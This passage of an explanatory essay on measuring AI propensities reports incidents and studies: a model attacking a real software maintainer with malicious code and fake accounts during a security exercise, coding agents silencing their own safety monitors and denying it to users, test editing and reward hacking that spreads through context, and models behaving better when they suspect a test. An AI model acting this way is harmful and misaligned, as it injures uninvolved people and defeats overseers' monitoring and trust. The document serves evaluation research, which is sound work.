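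Chance can create a milder version of the problem. Suppose an investigator screens 200 prefixes, all with a true rate of 10%, and draws five samples from each. One or two of the prefixes will probably show the act in at least three of their five samples. If the investigator reports rates of 60% or more for those prefixes, the estimates will be too high because the prefixes were selected for their chance results. The investigator can correct this by drawing fresh samples from the selected prefixes and excluding the original samples from the estimates.

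A high recurrence rate can also result from a low sampling temperature. Suppose that at a single decision point, with temperature 1, the model has a 55% chance of choosing to edit the test and a 45% chance of choosing to repair the code. At temperature $\tau$, the sampling software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The edit becomes 73% likely at a temperature of 0.2, and at zero the software picks it essentially every time. If the agent runs at temperature zero, the operators should expect the edit, but they shouldn't take perfect agreement between their samples as evidence that the model strongly prefers it.

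Stored responses are a worse problem than low variety, because a service that returns the same stored response 25 times has supplied only one sample. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) guarded against this by counting the distinct outputs for each combination of model, prompt and temperature before estimating any failure rate. Identical outputs do not prove that a response was stored, since a model can easily generate the same short refusal twice, but they would be more suspicious in long agent runs.

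Recurrence is good evidence of a propensity when the operators choose tasks by a rule that ignores how earlier runs ended. Suppose they pick 20 repositories at random from the class they named, run the agent several times in each from a clean start, and establish that it edits the tests more than half the time in every one. They can then be 95% confident that it would do the same in at least 86% of the repositories in the class. This meets the definition of an act that the weights drive, with the threshold set at 50%, but only for that class. If all 20 jobs used the same starting instructions, the result covers only jobs with those instructions.

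### What a low rate leaves open

When no run repeats the act, the number of runs determines how low a rate operators can claim. To show with 95% confidence that an act occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs in which it never occurs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran into this limit even on templated arithmetic problems, where some models failed too rarely for its test budget to detect any failures.

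Estimating a rare rate takes more samples than bounding it. According to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reliably estimating the probability of a one-in-100,000 event may take about a million direct samples. Rates this low can matter in practice. They cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior would appear about 2,500 times a day.

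The method requires less computation while still drawing every token from the original model. It starts many responses at once with equal weights and pauses them at checkpoints. There it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the event, judging from the model's internal activity. It then copies responses in the promising groups and drops some in the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

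Suppose 100 responses start with a weight of 0.01 each, and at the first checkpoint two of them look promising. The method replaces these two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy weighs 0.0004. It keeps 50 of the others, which share the remaining 0.98. If ten of the promising copies and none of the others end in the event, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. Direct sampling would most likely have found no event among the 100 responses.

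A poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The experiments covered single responses to fixed prompts. An agent would be harder to sample this way, because every copy would need its own snapshot of the environment at each checkpoint and because operators of a closed model usually cannot see its internal activity.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst cases instead. They estimate, for each query, the probability $p_i$ that a response contains the unwanted behavior. If a deployment handles $n$ queries with one response each, the chance of at least one such response is

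$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A few queries with unusually high $p_i$ often account for most of this risk, and a small test is likely to miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p_i)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. In theory, the highest expected score grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to these ten scores and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 for models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that the deployed model receives the same kinds of queries as the test.

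Rerunning the same jobs many times can miss misbehavior that occurs only under a condition those jobs lack. Suppose an agent always edits the tests in one kind of repository, which makes up one in a thousand of its jobs, and never does so elsewhere. If the operators pick 100 jobs at random and run each 50 times, there is a 90% chance that none of the jobs involves that kind of repository and all 5,000 runs come back clean. Applying the $3/n$ rule to those runs would lead the operators to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.06%, when the true average is 0.1%. Running 5,000 different jobs once each would have missed the problem less than 1% of the time.

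The condition may also be a feature of the test itself. In replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally did not attack. The researchers think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Anthropic's earlier models. If so, more replays of the same kind would reproduce the low rate without showing what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test.

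## Telling a model's propensity from the effect of its situation

A recurrence rate belongs to one model in one context. To separate the two, investigators change them in turn. Let $r(M,c)$ be the share of continuations in which model $M$ commits the act from context $c$. If they keep the model and edit the context, the difference

$$r(M,c)-r(M,c')$$

is the effect of the edit on that model. If they keep the context and let another model $M'$ continue from it, the difference

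$$r(M,c)-r(M',c)$$

is the effect of swapping the weights at that one point. Neither difference is a propensity, which they can estimate only by putting the model into many new situations.

Suppose the coding agent edits the tests in 90% of continuations when its context includes its earlier remark that a test is outdated, and in 10% without the remark. If a second model's rates are 85% and 5%, the remark explains most of the behavior in both models. If they are instead 10% and 5%, the remark has a large effect on the first model and almost none on the second. Statisticians call the difference between the two effects an interaction, which here is (90 − 10) − (10 − 5), or 75 percentage points. It then makes no sense to divide the 90% into a part due to the weights and a part due to the context, because changing either one lowers the rate to 10%.

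These comparisons have different weaknesses. A fact added early in a long transcript conflicts with everything the agent wrote afterward without that information. A second model has to continue a history it didn't produce. New scenarios avoid both problems, but someone has to invent them, and the model may recognize them as tests. AISI used all three comparisons to investigate an attack by Claude Mythos 5 on a software developer unconnected to the exercise the model was working on.

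### An attack on a real maintainer

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data, the flag. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

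In the most serious run, the model failed to get into the network and then targeted the maintainer of a small open-source project as a way in. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

The model's reasoning during the run was ambiguous. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model judged that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", yet the model kept treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI could not say in August when the agent understood that it was acting in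 the real world. If the model had made an honest mistake about who the maintainer was, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this prediction in the investigation AISI published in October 2026. They compacted Mythos 5's history when it was about to submit the malicious code, using the same procedure as in the original exercise. They then edited the summary and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A summary keeps only the main points of a run, so a new fact can appear in it as something the agent learned earlier without contradicting hundreds of old steps. A separate program simulated the tool results using information from the original transcripts, so nothing the model did reached the internet.

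The original summary biased models toward treating the people involved as fictional, because it called them "personas" and used the word "sim". The researchers replaced this wording in every version, including the baseline. They then prepared 16 clarifications, including that the machine was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the account had turned up through a chance keyword match. Others were that the account was outside the authorized targets, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the flag in any case.

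The team drew 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, or 225 per model in total. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25, which puts its true rate under those conditions above about 86%. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or even just prepared another hostile step.

The researchers then added a section to the fully edited summary. In it, they repeated that the maintainer was real and out of scope, and told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. The attack continued in 3 of 25 samples.

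A drop from 25 to 3 is far too large to be chance, so the context could stop this behavior in most samples. But facts about the maintainer had not been enough, even though one was that the maintainer was out of scope. Unlike those facts, the extra section gave a direct order. Its position at the end of the summary may also have helped, since a reminder worked best when it came last in Anthropic's replays of an earlier incident.

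The 25 out of 25 result is also harder to interpret because the edited summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, with notes on how to carry it out. The summary described the maintainer as an uninvolved person in one place and as the next target in another. Part of the rate may reflect how readily Mythos 5 follows a plan in its own notes, and sampling from a summary without the plan would show how much of it does. The prohibition was also in an unusual place. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators would normally state such a limit in the standing instructions or the user's request, where a model might give it more weight.

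### What the model said when asked

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 direct questions from the same edited summaries instead of letting it continue. With few clarifications, it usually gave the wrong answer. It needed an average of about four before it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The attack rate did not change as the answers improved. With most of the clarifications, the model typically described the attack as harmful in one sample and continued it in another sample from the same text.

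This result is evidence that the attacks were not an honest mistake. If the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, the attacks should have become rarer as it became more likely to say the maintainer was real. But the inference has a gap, because asking the model about harm makes it consider harm, and nothing in the task does. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm. In many runs, the model may not have considered whether the attack would cause harm, even though it would have answered correctly if asked.

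In the same kind of experiment, Opus 4.7 behaved like a model that was mistaken about its authorization. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues to the transcript that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. In another incident from the same series, Mythos 5's behavior changed little when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

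The AISI team also tracked how Mythos 5's answers changed during an attack by asking it about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 continuations with all 16 clarifications. The further the attack had gone, the more often the model said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. To check whether new evidence could explain this, the researchers gave Opus 5 the tool results without Mythos 5's reasoning and asked whether they were evidence for or against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. Opus 5 judged that they were evidence against a link in 18 of the 25 runs, evidence for one in a single run, and neither in the other six. The belief apparently grew stronger because the model was attacking, not because of what it observed.

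Mythos 5's arguments were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. The model took this as a sign that the designers of the exercise had planted it, but many human developers keep such a file. In 34% of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution, which is the point in dispute.

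The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reaches conclusions because they let it continue its task. They note that Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. They also note that every invalid justification supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and a model that reasoned badly for any reason could reach only that wrong conclusion. A better test of whether the model's errors favor continuing would be an exercise in which believing that the target is simulated would block the task.

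Some of Anthropic's evidence avoids this difficulty. Anthropic took tool results from the run in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package, and showed them one at a time to new instances of Mythos 5 that had not read the rest of the run. These instances were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. The weights and the tool results were the same in both cases and only the task history differed, so the history made the model interpret the results less accurately.

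A tendency to press on explains these experiments better than an honest belief that the target was simulated. But calling this tendency "a propensity to finish the task at other people's expense" may be too simple. One of the 16 clarifications was that the attack would not reach the flag, and an agent that cared only about the flag should have dropped the attack. The data fit better with a model that persists in an approach it has already chosen and finds reasons to think the approach is harmless and will work.

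The origin of this tendency is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models whose reasoning ends in whatever conclusion helps to complete a task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic, which did have access, found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, but the rate did not rise as training went on. This is evidence against the idea that the model steadily learned the habit from these rewards. An earlier stage of training may still have produced it, or reinforcement learning may have failed to remove it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

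### The same summary in other models

Ten models continued from the edited summaries, for a total of 2,250 samples, and carried on the attack in 42% of them. If Mythos 5 attacked in nearly all of its 225 samples, the other nine models averaged about 36%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked.

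The situation at that point was therefore enough to make models from two companies take hostile actions. The remaining difference between Mythos 5 and the other models is evidence about the weights, but only for this one summary. The gap between statements and actions also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

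Models that did not continue usually left the earlier hostile step in place, even though they had read in the summary that "they" had already targeted the maintainer. The experiment classifies such a sample as stopping, though a maintainer might disagree.

Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replays, by contrast, three other models started the attack far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic counted how often a model began the attack, while AISI counted how often it continued one already under way. Both results could hold if most models rarely begin such an attack but often continue one they find in their own notes. If so, the choice of model matters most before the plan exists, after which the context matters more.

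### A hundred new scenarios

The results so far all come from a single incident, which the investigators chose because Mythos 5 had misbehaved in it. To see how common the behavior is, Järviniemi and colleagues automatically generated 100 different scenarios. Each placed the model in a simulated security exercise with a stated target and opened with a compaction message about earlier failed attempts. A second language model, Opus 5, simulated the environment through Petri, an open-source automated auditing tool released by Anthropic in 2025. The researchers recorded how far each run went, from looking into an outside party to the final stage of trying to deliver malicious code to it.

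| Model | Runs | Runs that reached the final stage | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
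| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, and it was the only model that never developed and tested one. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks, and when it gave up, it mostly cited practical difficulties. The AISI replay removed many of those difficulties by having the model take over a prepared attack with a working account already in place, and GPT-5.5 attacked frequently there. Its zero in the new scenarios is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might score much higher.

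The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low. Its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs filled the million-token context window before reaching the turn limit. The researchers did not let the models compact their histories in this evaluation, and they think longer runs might have produced more attacks.

Opus 5 is the clearest example of how much the situation can matter. It reached the final stage in only 1% of runs across the new scenarios, but it attacked frequently when it continued from the summary of the incident. The two results are not directly comparable because the replay also counted preparation, but a rate measured only at the incident would have made Opus 5 look much more dangerous than it was in most of the new scenarios. Mythos 5 scored high in both the replay and the new scenarios.

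The 60% for Mythos 5 is an average over 100 scenarios, but an average this high limits how uneven the rates can be. If a share $f$ of the scenarios has a rate above some threshold $t$, the average can be at most $f+(1-f)t$, so

$$f\ \ge\ \frac{0.6-t}{1-t}.$$

For a threshold of 10%, $f$ is at least 0.56, so ignoring sampling error, Mythos 5 must have had a rate above 10% in more than half of the scenarios. For GPT-6 Astra, the same formula gives a lower bound of only 24% of scenarios, and its average could in principle come from a minority of scenarios in which it nearly always attacked.

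With the threshold set at 10%, Mythos 5's attacks therefore meet the numerical part of the definition of a weight-driven act. They don't meet the requirement of a fresh context, because every run opened with a record of failed attempts. The result applies to a model in the middle of a job that is going badly, and it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack if it started the same exercise without that record.

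The class is also narrow. All the scenarios were security exercises, and the researchers had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous security work. They state that their findings don't cover other kinds of task. Anthropic wrote in September that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. In its October analysis, quoted in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the company said the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". Both statements are judgments, and settling the matter would take a similar set of scenarios outside security, such as office or coding work in which the quickest way to complete a task harms someone uninvolved.

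Even within security exercises, the rate depends heavily on the scenario. In an Anthropic exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for the final stage were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two evaluations counted different acts, so their figures can't be compared directly. But a model has less reason to go outside the scope when it can still reach the flag legitimately, so anyone reporting these models' propensity should specify the kind of exercise.

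### Whether later models improved or recognized the test

Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 all did far better than Mythos 5 in the AISI scenarios. The cause may be better training or evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

The measured attack rate will be too high if a model attacks more readily because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects no one to get hurt, and too low if it holds back because it thinks the exercise is a test of its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' full reasoning for both beliefs.

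In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and every other model in fewer than 10%. Astra was right, so its 32% rate may not predict what it would do on a real network. The researchers therefore left it out of their main comparison on the incident, but they still count its attacks as misconduct because the attacks went beyond the task even inside the simulation.

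Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterward what the exercise was for. The later Anthropic models suspected a test much more often, both during the task and when asked. The models that attacked least were also the ones that suspected a test most, so AISI is not confident that better alignment explains their lower attack rates. Anthropic is more inclined to credit training. In September it reported that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. The two organizations still disagreed about the reason in October, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

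A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model recognizes the test in a share $a$ of runs and never attacks in those, while in the others it attacks as often as Mythos 5 did overall. Its measured rate is then

$$r=(1-a)\times 0.6.$$

Test recognition alone could explain Opus 5's 1% attack rate only if the model recognized the test in 98.3% of runs, and Mythos 5.1's 0.3% only if it did so in 99.5%. If Opus 5 recognized the test in only 80% of runs, it attacked in at most 5% of the others, which is still far below 60%. So unless the later models recognized the test in almost every run, they must also have attacked less when they did not recognize it.

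This argument is suggestive, but it has two weak points. A model can recognize a test without writing that it does, so the true share of runs in which it suspects one may be higher than its written reasoning indicates. Suspicion may also arise just when the model encounters an outside target. The runs without suspicion would then mostly be ones in which the model never came close to attacking, and they would reveal little about what it does when it could attack and doesn't suspect a test. A cleaner experiment would keep the model and the scenario fixed and vary only the details that make the exercise look like a test. If removing those details raised the attack rate, awareness of the test would have been lowering it.

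A model's statement that it is in a simulation should not be a reason to discard a run either. Mythos 5 made such a statement about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that such statements appeared in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

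In AISI's work, Opus 5 simulated the environments in the 100 scenarios, classified the behavior in all the runs, and was one of the models tested. If it misjudges what counts as an attack, the error could affect every row of the table. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, so that METR can review them itself. For the incidents in Anthropic's own exercises, Anthropic signed a separate agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

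### OpenAI's monitoring incidents

In the AISI case, investigators had hundreds of replays for testing the competing explanations. OpenAI had much less evidence when it disclosed two incidents from October 2026 in which coding agents weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehavior. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates them to October 3 and 6. Both incidents happened during ordinary engineering work inside the company.

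In the first incident, a researcher told an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack, the company's chat service, while it gathered material there. The agent stopped the monitoring system from alerting people and reported only that it had sent no messages. In the second incident, a GPT-6 Astra agent had to reproduce part of an existing program. The finished work lacked the monitor, and when the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

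Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* gives details that support two explanations. Some suggest that the agents misunderstood what their users wanted. A broad instruction not to send messages could plausibly seem to cover automatic alerts, and the Astra agent was copying a design that it took as its standard. Other details are harder to explain as a simple misreading. The Sol agent had at first concluded that the instruction did not cover safety alerts, and a subagent working under it had warned against silencing them. The Astra agent had been explicitly told never to disable the monitor.

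OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It wants to find out whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". It plans to build paired evaluations, resample the agents' continuations from the same point, and examine the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text).

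A paired evaluation runs the same job in two versions that differ in one respect. To test whether an agent tends to target monitoring specifically, one version could contain a misalignment monitor and the other an equally inconvenient component with a different purpose, such as a cost reporter. If the agent removes both equally often, it is probably careless with any component that gets in its way. If it removes the monitor in 30% of runs and the cost reporter in 10%, the component's purpose affects the agent's behavior. Detecting this difference reliably would take roughly 60 independent runs of each version.

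Another pair could test understanding directly, with one version explaining why the monitor has to stay on. If the explanation ends the behavior, misunderstanding becomes a more likely cause. OpenAI would have to score what the agents do as well as how they answer, because an agent that correctly explains why monitoring matters may still remove the monitor. Mythos 5, for example, could correctly state that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. Explaining the monitor's purpose might also make the exercise look like a test of alignment, which alone could reduce the rate of the behavior.

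Resampling could locate the step at which the behavior became likely. For the Sol agent, the obvious place to resample from is just before it reversed its decision about the alerts. If most continuations keep the alerts on, the reversal was an unlikely outcome. If most reverse the decision, investigators could edit the instruction about Slack and sample again to see whether that instruction was responsible. The Astra agent weakened the monitoring requirement when it handed the work to a subagent. Investigators could resample the handover to see how often the wording weakens, then give the subagent the original wording and see whether it keeps the monitor. They could also replay the user's question about the monitor, with and without a plain record of the removal in the context. If the agent stops denying the removal when the record is there, it had probably lost track of the change. If it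 still denies the removal, an honest error is much less plausible.

A model's internal activations might help when its actions and statements don't settle the question. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, on cases in which a model is known to be either deceiving someone or merely mistaken, and then apply it to the moment when Astra denied removing the monitor. The result's reliability depends on how closely the training cases resemble the incident. Anthropic examined activations from its own incidents and found only weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted.

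## Misbehavior carried forward by the context

Once an agent has misbehaved, the record of what it did becomes part of the context the model uses to choose its next action. Suppose the coding agent edits a test on its first repair job and then starts a second job in the same context. The context now shows that the agent can write to the test files and that the edited tests passed. It also shows test editing as an ordinary step in a repair, to which nobody objected. It may even include the agent's plan to "update the remaining tests", which the agent carries out in its next action. All of this makes another edit more likely, although the model's weights have not changed.

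Since 2024, researchers have used the term in-context reward hacking for shortcuts that a model picks up while it works, without any update to its weights. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which bad feedback was enough to cause it. A model wrote a correct program that failed two tests because the tests were wrong. After seeing one of these failures, the model rewrote the program to satisfy the wrong test, and the new version failed most of a hidden set of correct tests. A restart would discard the bad revision, but the wrong test would remain and could prompt the same revision again.

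### What restarts save over ten tasks

In a hypothetical example, an agent has ten tasks to do. It has a 10% chance of hacking a task if its context contains no earlier hack, and a 90% chance if its context contains one.

If the agent does all ten tasks in one context, the chance that the context is still clean at task $n$ is $0.9^{n-1}$. With $a$ for the lower rate and $b$ for the higher one, the chance of a hack on that task is

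$$a(1-a)^{n-1}+b\,[1-(1-a)^{n-1}]=b-(b-a)(1-a)^{n-1}.$$

This rises from 10% on the first task to 59% on the tenth. Adding up all $N$ tasks gives the expected number of hacks:

$$Nb-(b-a)\,\frac{1-(1-a)^N}{a}=9-8\times0.651\approx3.8.$$

If the operators instead start each task in a fresh context, the expected number of hacks is 10 × 10%, or 1.0. The chance of at least one hack is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, with either arrangement, because the two are identical until the first hack. Restarting only reduces the number of hacks after the first. Batches with at least one hack average 5.8 hacks in a continuous context and 1.5 with fresh contexts.

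How much restarting helps depends on the kind of harm. If each hack spoils one repair, cutting the average from 3.8 to 1.0 is a large gain. If a single act can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a production database, the restarts leave the chance of that damage at 65%.

Operators can get most of the benefit without restarting after every task. A single restart after the fifth task lowers the expected number of hacks to 2.4. Restarting only when a monitor detects a hack lowers it to 1.6, even if the monitor misses half of the hacks, because an agent that keeps hacking gives the monitor more chances to catch it.

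The example assumes that the risk stays at 10% until the first hack. If the risk instead grows as failures accumulate in the context, restarts can also help prevent the first hack. Suppose the risk is 2% on the first task and rises by two percentage points with each further task in the same context. The chance of at least one hack in ten tasks is then 69% in a single context and 18% with a fresh context for each task.

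### Is hacking "addictive"?

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) measured this kind of repetition in games. Its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, surrounds text games with a mock file system and plants ways to cheat in it, so that a program can detect each use. In one experiment, agents played Wordle, where the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word, and the answer was in a file the agent could open. The benchmark counts any reading of that file as a hack, although the instructions did not forbid it.

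Each model played 20 series of ten games, with the earlier games of each series still in its context. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in some series, while Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never did. The three models that hacked often played several games before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always hacked again, at a much higher rate than they did overall. Roth and colleagues describe hacking as "addictive".

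That word suggests that hacking once makes an agent more inclined to hack again, but the same pattern would appear if opening the file only taught the agent where the answers are. Suppose an agent is always 90% likely to use an answer file it knows about, but has only a small chance of finding one in any given game. Its hack rate will be low before the first hack and 90% afterward, even though its willingness to cheat never changes.

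Another of the benchmark's experiments supports this explanation. Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where to find the file containing the answer. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, the two models that never hacked in the ten-game series, opened the file in every run at that level and in none at the five harder levels, where they would have had to find it themselves. Being told the location was enough to make them hack, even with no earlier hack in the context. However, the prompt may also have seemed to invite them to use the file, so knowing the location may not explain the whole increase.

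A reasoning trace from Gemini 3.1 Pro also shows knowledge carried over from an earlier game. After using a decrypted file in the previous game, the model set out to check whether the same approach would work in the new one. Roth and colleagues cite the repetition as evidence that the hacks were deliberate. That conclusion is reasonable, but deliberately reusing a known shortcut doesn't mean the model is becoming more inclined to use it.

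The comparison is also weak because games played after a hack come later in the series, when the model has lost more games, and those losses alone could push it toward cheating. A cleaner experiment would use two new groups of agents. One would learn where the file is from a neutral folder listing, with no record of anyone opening it. The other would receive a record of an earlier hack, but the file would have moved to an unknown place. If hacking is addictive, agents in the second group should search for the file more than agents with no record at all.

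If an agent repeats the misbehavior because it knows about the shortcut, a fresh context removes that knowledge but leaves the agent just as willing to take the shortcut. Restarting then contains the misbehavior only until the new run finds the file, which might take one command.

The benchmark's main score would not detect carry-over in the ten-task example. A series counts as hacked if any game in it was hacked, so the continuous context and the fresh ones would both score 65%. To measure what a restart prevents, operators need to count the hacks in each series.

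### What the record adds

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of the record, because the agents moved on to a new problem. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. On the first problem, some agents saw a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while others saw an empty record. On the second problem, all agents saw an empty record.

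When both problems belonged to one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. There were 84 conversations in each group, so chance can't explain the difference. Knowing where an old answer was would not help with a new problem, but writing code that returns whatever the faulty test expects still works. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the effect of committing one, because most agents that saw the accepted cheat copied it.

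In another experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents per group, the seven-point difference is compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 17 points. Replacing the conversation with notes removed most, and possibly all, of the carry-over, but did not lower the 32% rate in the comparison group.

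Vaid's other experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, help explain why the record has such a strong effect. Showing a lone agent a working cheat without indicating who wrote it raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, which is roughly the effect of supplying a method. A sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests had a larger effect. Thirty of 68 agents cheated with that sentence and an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. When the record contained both a cheat and its acceptance, 96% of agents copied the cheat. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%.

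Both permission and method therefore seem to matter. A restart removes an accepted cheat from the agent's history, but it keeps any sentence about acceptance in the starting instructions.

Vaid also varied who had supposedly written the cheat. All 84 agents copied it when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. These agents had made no earlier attempt, so reading that they had cheated was enough to make most of them cheat. A cheat attributed to them had no more influence than one attributed to a teammate, which is further evidence against addiction in the narrow sense. It also means that misbehavior can spread between agents that share a record.

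Models differ greatly in how far they follow such a record. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, found a similar spread with 100 short scenarios in fields such as finance and healthcare. In each scenario, the model read a list of three harmful actions already taken and chose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. With neutral instructions, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%.

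Part of Gemini's rate came from the order of the options, since the rate fell to 47% on average when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged them. All the neutral runs also began with a harmful history. They show that some models continue a harmful course when a safe alternative is listed, but not how often those models would have chosen the unsafe action after a harmless history.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal under pressure in a simulation of stock trading for a fictional hedge fund. But they often drifted from the goal when they took over the context of a weaker agent that had already done so.

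### Resuming an unsafe plan

Misbehavior carries over most strongly in these studies when an action is already prepared. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, medical communication and refunds. In each scenario, the agent has four tools. Two inspect the situation, one commits a prohibited act, and one resolves the problem safely.

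Wu and colleagues produced unsafe histories by giving harmful requests to a version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals. They stopped it after it had called the prohibited tool but before the call took effect. They then gave this history to the model under test as its own earlier work and told it to continue. Using a protected log, they counted only the prohibited acts that the tested model carried out itself.

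For comparison, each model also did a legitimate task in the same setting and received the harmful request directly in a new context. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model committed the prohibited act.

| Model | Legitimate task | Harmful request in a new context | Unsafe run resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
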